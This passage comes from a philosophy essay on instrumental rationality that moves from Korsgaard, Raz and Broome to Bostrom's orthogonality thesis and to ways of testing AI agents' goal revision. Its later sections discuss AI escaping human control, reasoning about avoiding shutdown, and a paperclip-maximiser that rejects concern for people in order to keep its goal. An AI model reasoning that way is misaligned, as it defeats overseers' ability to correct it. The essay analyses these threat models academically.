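Korsgaard thinks this difficulty is fatal to the purely instrumental view. Her argument, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008; first published in 1997) and *The Myth of Egoism*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle can guide people only if they can violate it.
2. If a person's end is whatever he most wants, he can't knowingly violate the principle that he should take the means to it. Whenever he fails to take them, he either has a false belief or wants something else more.
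3. So having an end must involve more than wanting something. The person must commit himself to it as something he has reason to pursue.
4. There is therefore no requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also requirements about which ends to have.

On this account, the man who never acts is irrational because he does not do what he has committed himself to. The successful poisoner carries out his commitment but can't justify it, so he also falls short of what practical reason requires.

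The second step is a strong objection to Hume. If nobody could knowingly break the rule "take the means to your ends", it would only describe how desires work. One response is to accept that conclusion. Finlay (2023), writing in the Humean tradition in *Against All Reason*, doubts that reason includes any instrumental norm. But someone who accepts the conclusion can no longer say that a skilled planner meets a standard of rationality by taking the means to his ends.

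The last step is weaker. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to ends they don't endorse. In his example of procrastination, a student who ought to be writing an essay may plan a day at the beach while believing she has no good reason to go. She has decided to go, which is more than wanting to. If she then forgets to check the train times, she has failed by a standard her decision sets. So a requirement to take the means to an end could depend on what people decide, without any requirement about what they should decide. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of conditional commands, also holds that instrumental norms don't depend on moral ones.

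Another of Korsgaard's arguments bears directly on decision theory. Suppose an addict wants heroin and also wants to keep his job. He can use the instrumental principle to work out how to get either, but not to decide which to give up. Some people say he should satisfy as many of his desires as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Korsgaard replies that this gives him a new end, overall satisfaction, and requires him to rank it above everything else he wants. Others say he doesn't "really" want the heroin. She thinks they are relying on an unstated judgement about what it is rational to want.

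Decision theorists can reply that they ask the addict only to choose according to his ranking of complete outcomes, such as heroin without the job or the job without heroin, not to seek overall satisfaction. This answers her objection, but it implies that if he ranks heroin first, he is rational to take it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion already thinks that rationality requires more than fitting choices to preferences.

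### Raz's argument

Raz denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. He argues that reasons for taking the means to a goal come from the goal's value, whether or not the person has adopted it. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill someone. Raz also imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old because the child needs to eat.

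Raz still thinks the man who never uses his arsenic has what he calls an executive defect, meaning that he isn't functioning properly as an agent. His uncle is lucky that he has it, but the man deserves no credit for that. The successful poisoner doesn't have this defect. His failure concerns reasons, since he had no good reason to kill his uncle and could have known that.

According to Raz, the same executive defects affect how people choose their ends. A teacher may believe that she ought to care about how well she teaches but, through weakness of will, never come to care. Or she may care, but never write the comments on essays that she knows her students need. Only the second case looks like instrumental irrationality, yet her weakness is the same in both. Dithering can prevent someone from adopting a goal as easily as from pursuing one. Raz concludes that no special set of standards governs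 the step from ends to means.

This is convincing about people, but shared weaknesses don't show that skill at choosing means requires an ability to judge ends. Raz accepts that many animals pursue ends, and try again when they fail, although they can't adopt those ends for reasons. He thinks that in humans the ability to reason about ends transforms the simpler abilities, so that even eating becomes something people deliberate about. Even if he is right about humans, a chess engine can look for better moves without being able to ask whether winning matters. It remains an open question whether the two abilities come together in machines.

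### Coherence without approval

Perhaps the man who never acts is irrational because his intentions don't fit together, whatever his ends are. John Broome developed this idea by applying "ought" to the whole conditional, so that a person ought to (take the means if he intends the end). He can comply equally well by taking the means or by giving up the end, so it doesn't follow that the poisoner ought to use the arsenic.

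Wallace defends a similar requirement by pointing to the man's beliefs. The man believes that he can kill his uncle, that he can do it only if he intends to poison the tea, and that he has no such intention. These beliefs are inconsistent, which is a fault even in someone whose ends are terrible. Raz replies that the man's false belief that he can kill his uncle does little harm. People who wrongly think they can do something usually waste effort trying, but this man makes no effort. So the false belief may be a symptom of his irrationality rather than an explanation of it.

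Raz also objects to Broome's requirement. If the poisoner has a reason to either take the means or give up the end, then taking the means is one way of doing what he has reason to do. That seems to give him a reason to use the arsenic after all. Broome answers with the example of a man who has a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of him would prevent the hunger, and so would killing himself, but Broome thinks it obvious that he has no reason at all to kill himself. Raz thinks he may have one, but one so slight that mentioning it would be misleading.

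Broome's example is hard to dismiss, but he later found a better solution by giving up the claim that people always have a reason to meet the requirements of rationality. A standard can require something without giving anyone a reason to comply, just as the rules of chess require a bishop to move diagonally without giving anyone a reason to play chess. We can therefore say that the man who never acts violates a requirement of coherence, and that the successful poisoner meets it, without approving of poisoning.

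This reply shows that the instrumental standard can stand on its own, but it makes it less clear why coherence matters. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of this wider problem, which Niko Kolodny has explored. Incoherence can even be an improvement. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly observes that a person may fail to take the means to his end because he has half-consciously recognised that he shouldn't. If the second man can't bring himself to use the arsenic because he dimly sees that his uncle's life matters, he is responding to a better reason than any he had for his plan.

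All these philosophers, except a strict follower of Hume, can criticise the man who still intends the murder but never acts. None of them has to criticise how the successful poisoner chose his means, but they disagree about whether his choice of end is irrational. The instrumental view explains well one standard that he meets, but neither Hume nor Simon has shown that there is no other standard he could fail.

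### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Knowing how intelligent a system is therefore doesn't tell you what its final goals are. A chess engine illustrates this on a small scale. If a programmer reverses the sign of its scores, the engine will use the same search to lose as skilfully as it once won.

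Bostrom states the thesis in terms of intelligence, not rationality or reason, and by intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and many people would agree. But the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, so he would not be a counterexample to the thesis.

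With this wording, critics of the instrumental view can accept the orthogonality thesis and still believe that a superintelligent poisoner would be deeply irrational. So the thesis doesn't support the claim that ends are neither rational nor irrational, and critics can't refute the thesis by showing that some ends are irrational. They would have to show that a sufficiently intelligent system couldn't have those ends, or couldn't keep them.

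*The domain of orthogonality* makes an argument of that kind. If moral truths are self-motivating, so that anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them, then many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. This assumes that such truths exist, that high intelligence is enough to discover them, and that they move every kind of mind that discovers them. The successful poisoner is a problem for the last assumption, since he may know perfectly well that murder is wrong. One could answer that he doesn't fully understand what he claims to know, but then "fully understanding" a moral truth may mean nothing more than being moved by it.

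The thesis also concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The goals AI systems will probably have depend on how developers train them, which the thesis does not address.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to humanity's survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people would lose control of it. Its second premise is the orthogonality thesis. According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise needs general intelligence, which covers everything human intelligence covers, whereas the second needs only instrumental intelligence. If so, the premises are about different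 kinds of intelligence, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

They think a system could escape human control only if it could look beyond its given task, and they argue that such a system should also be able to reflect on its goals. They object to accounts in which an AI can think of clever ways to avoid being switched off but never wonders whether its goal is worth pursuing.

In his reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström proposes to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Müller and Cannon offer ethical reasoning as a counterexample. Häggström answers that if the question is only whether the AI could have ethical thoughts, it could. Suppose an AI has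 the final goal of making paperclips and asks itself whether it should care about people instead. It could understand the question very well and calculate that caring about people would lead to fewer paperclips, which, given its present goal, is a reason not to change.

The paperclip example shows that an agent can have a thought about an end without being moved by it. Häggström's broader claim is less secure. Ethical reasoning can serve a goal, as when a politician uses it to win votes, but it can also lead her to give up that goal. Müller and Cannon likewise argue that skill in ethical reasoning can make an agent worse at achieving its goals.

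That argument doesn't make machines without those skills any safer. A system that never doubted its goal would pursue it more reliably, and prediction and planning could be enough to get it out of human control. It could realise that its operators might switch it off by thinking about obstacles, without judging the worth of its goal. The argument for risk is therefore valid if "intelligence" has the instrumental sense throughout, though its first premise needs its own defence. Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. But they have a good objection to anyone who predicts that AI will match people in every kind of thinking and then assumes that it will lack the kind that leads people to change their ends.

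### Machines that respond to reasons

In the conference paper *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks want the word "intelligence" to cover more than skill at finding means to an end. They start from Stuart Russell's criticism of machines that pursue fixed objectives. Designers who specify an objective badly could have the same trouble as King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

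A small calculation shows why uncertainty would help. Suppose a machine has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 40 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −60. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. If it asks first, and she rejects the plan whenever it would harm her, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 = 24. So the machine does better by asking, unless asking itself reduces the value to her by more than 24.

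But a machine that checks what its user wants could still help him poison someone. Wright and Sparks argue that a machine should also assess whether the ends people give it are good, and should respond to normative reasons, which are considerations that really count for or against something. They write that a machine that doesn't do what there is good normative reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however well it satisfies human preferences. They don't require machines to have the kind of freedom Kant thought moral agents need, and they doubt that machines will ever have it.

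As a statement about intelligence, this is too strong. A doctor who prescribes the standard drug, with no way of knowing that her patient has a rare allergy, doesn't do what there is most reason to do, but she has not been stupid. Elsewhere the paper calls for machines that reflect on reasons and respond to them appropriately, which is a better standard because it allows for bad luck and missing information.

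Whether a machine is called intelligent also matters less than how it is designed. Denying that a highly capable paperclip-maker is "really intelligent" doesn't make it any less capable or dangerous. A machine that judged ends for itself would also be risky, because it could judge them badly and resist correction. Wright and Sparks hope to explain why such a machine would still be uncertain about people's ends and seek their guidance. They would have to show that it would continue to do so after forming a confident opinion.

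### Three ways to revise a goal

Judging ends is easy to confuse with simpler kinds of revision. Suppose a charity tells an AI agent to raise as much money as possible for a statue of its founder. The agent might stop sending letters because few people reply to them. It might point out that the most profitable mailing list includes people another instruction forbids it to contact. Or it might judge the end itself, conclude that the statue isn't worth having, and give up the appeal. Each of these changes calls for different evidence.

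An evaluator can test whether an agent revises its subgoals by changing how well the letters work and seeing whether the agent stops sending them when they fail and starts again when they succeed. The agent should also stop if the money has already come in some other way. The model that sometimes picked up a useless key in a grid failed a test of this kind, because it kept pursuing a means it no longer needed. Ordinary measures of competence capture this ability fairly well, since an agent that can't drop a failing method will fail at most long tasks.

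An evaluator can test whether an agent notices conflicts between instructions by comparing tasks where two instructions clash with otherwise similar tasks where they don't. If the agent raises a problem in 90% of the conflicting cases and 10% of the others, it is nine times as likely to do so when there is a conflict. If it raises a problem in 90% of both, it is just cautious. But an agent can detect a conflict without a view about which instruction is better. A clerk who finds that two regulations contradict each other may ask her manager which one to follow.

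Refusing to work on the statue would not be enough to show that an agent had rejected a final end, because the statue may have been only a subgoal of following instructions or winning approval. The evaluator would first need evidence that the agent pursued the statue for its own sake, for instance by continuing when nobody had asked it to and nothing else it wanted depended on it.

She could then give the agent a reason to doubt that the statue is worth having, without changing its instructions or the available means. If it gives up the statue and doesn't return to it in new settings, that would be some evidence that it can revise a final end. To rule out suggestibility, she should give another copy an equally forceful but bad argument, which should not change its mind. She should also measure the agent's other ends beforehand. If she can predict from them that it will abandon the statue,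 instrumental reasoning is enough to explain the change.

A follower of Hume could always attribute an agent's apparent change of final end to a deeper end that nobody had measured. This is a serious explanation if he can use the deeper end to predict what the agent will reject next. If he can name it only afterwards, it explains the change no better than a utility function made up to fit one history. Even a real change of final end might be for the worse, so the evaluator would also have to judge whether the new end was better supported by reasons, which requires her to take a view on ends herself.

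The same difficulty arises with people. If the successful poisoner had thrown his arsenic away the night before, he might have done it because a detective had moved in next door, or because he had come to see that his uncle's life mattered. He would have behaved the same way that night in either case. A neighbour who wanted to know his reason could wait until the detective moved out and see whether the poisoner bought more arsenic.
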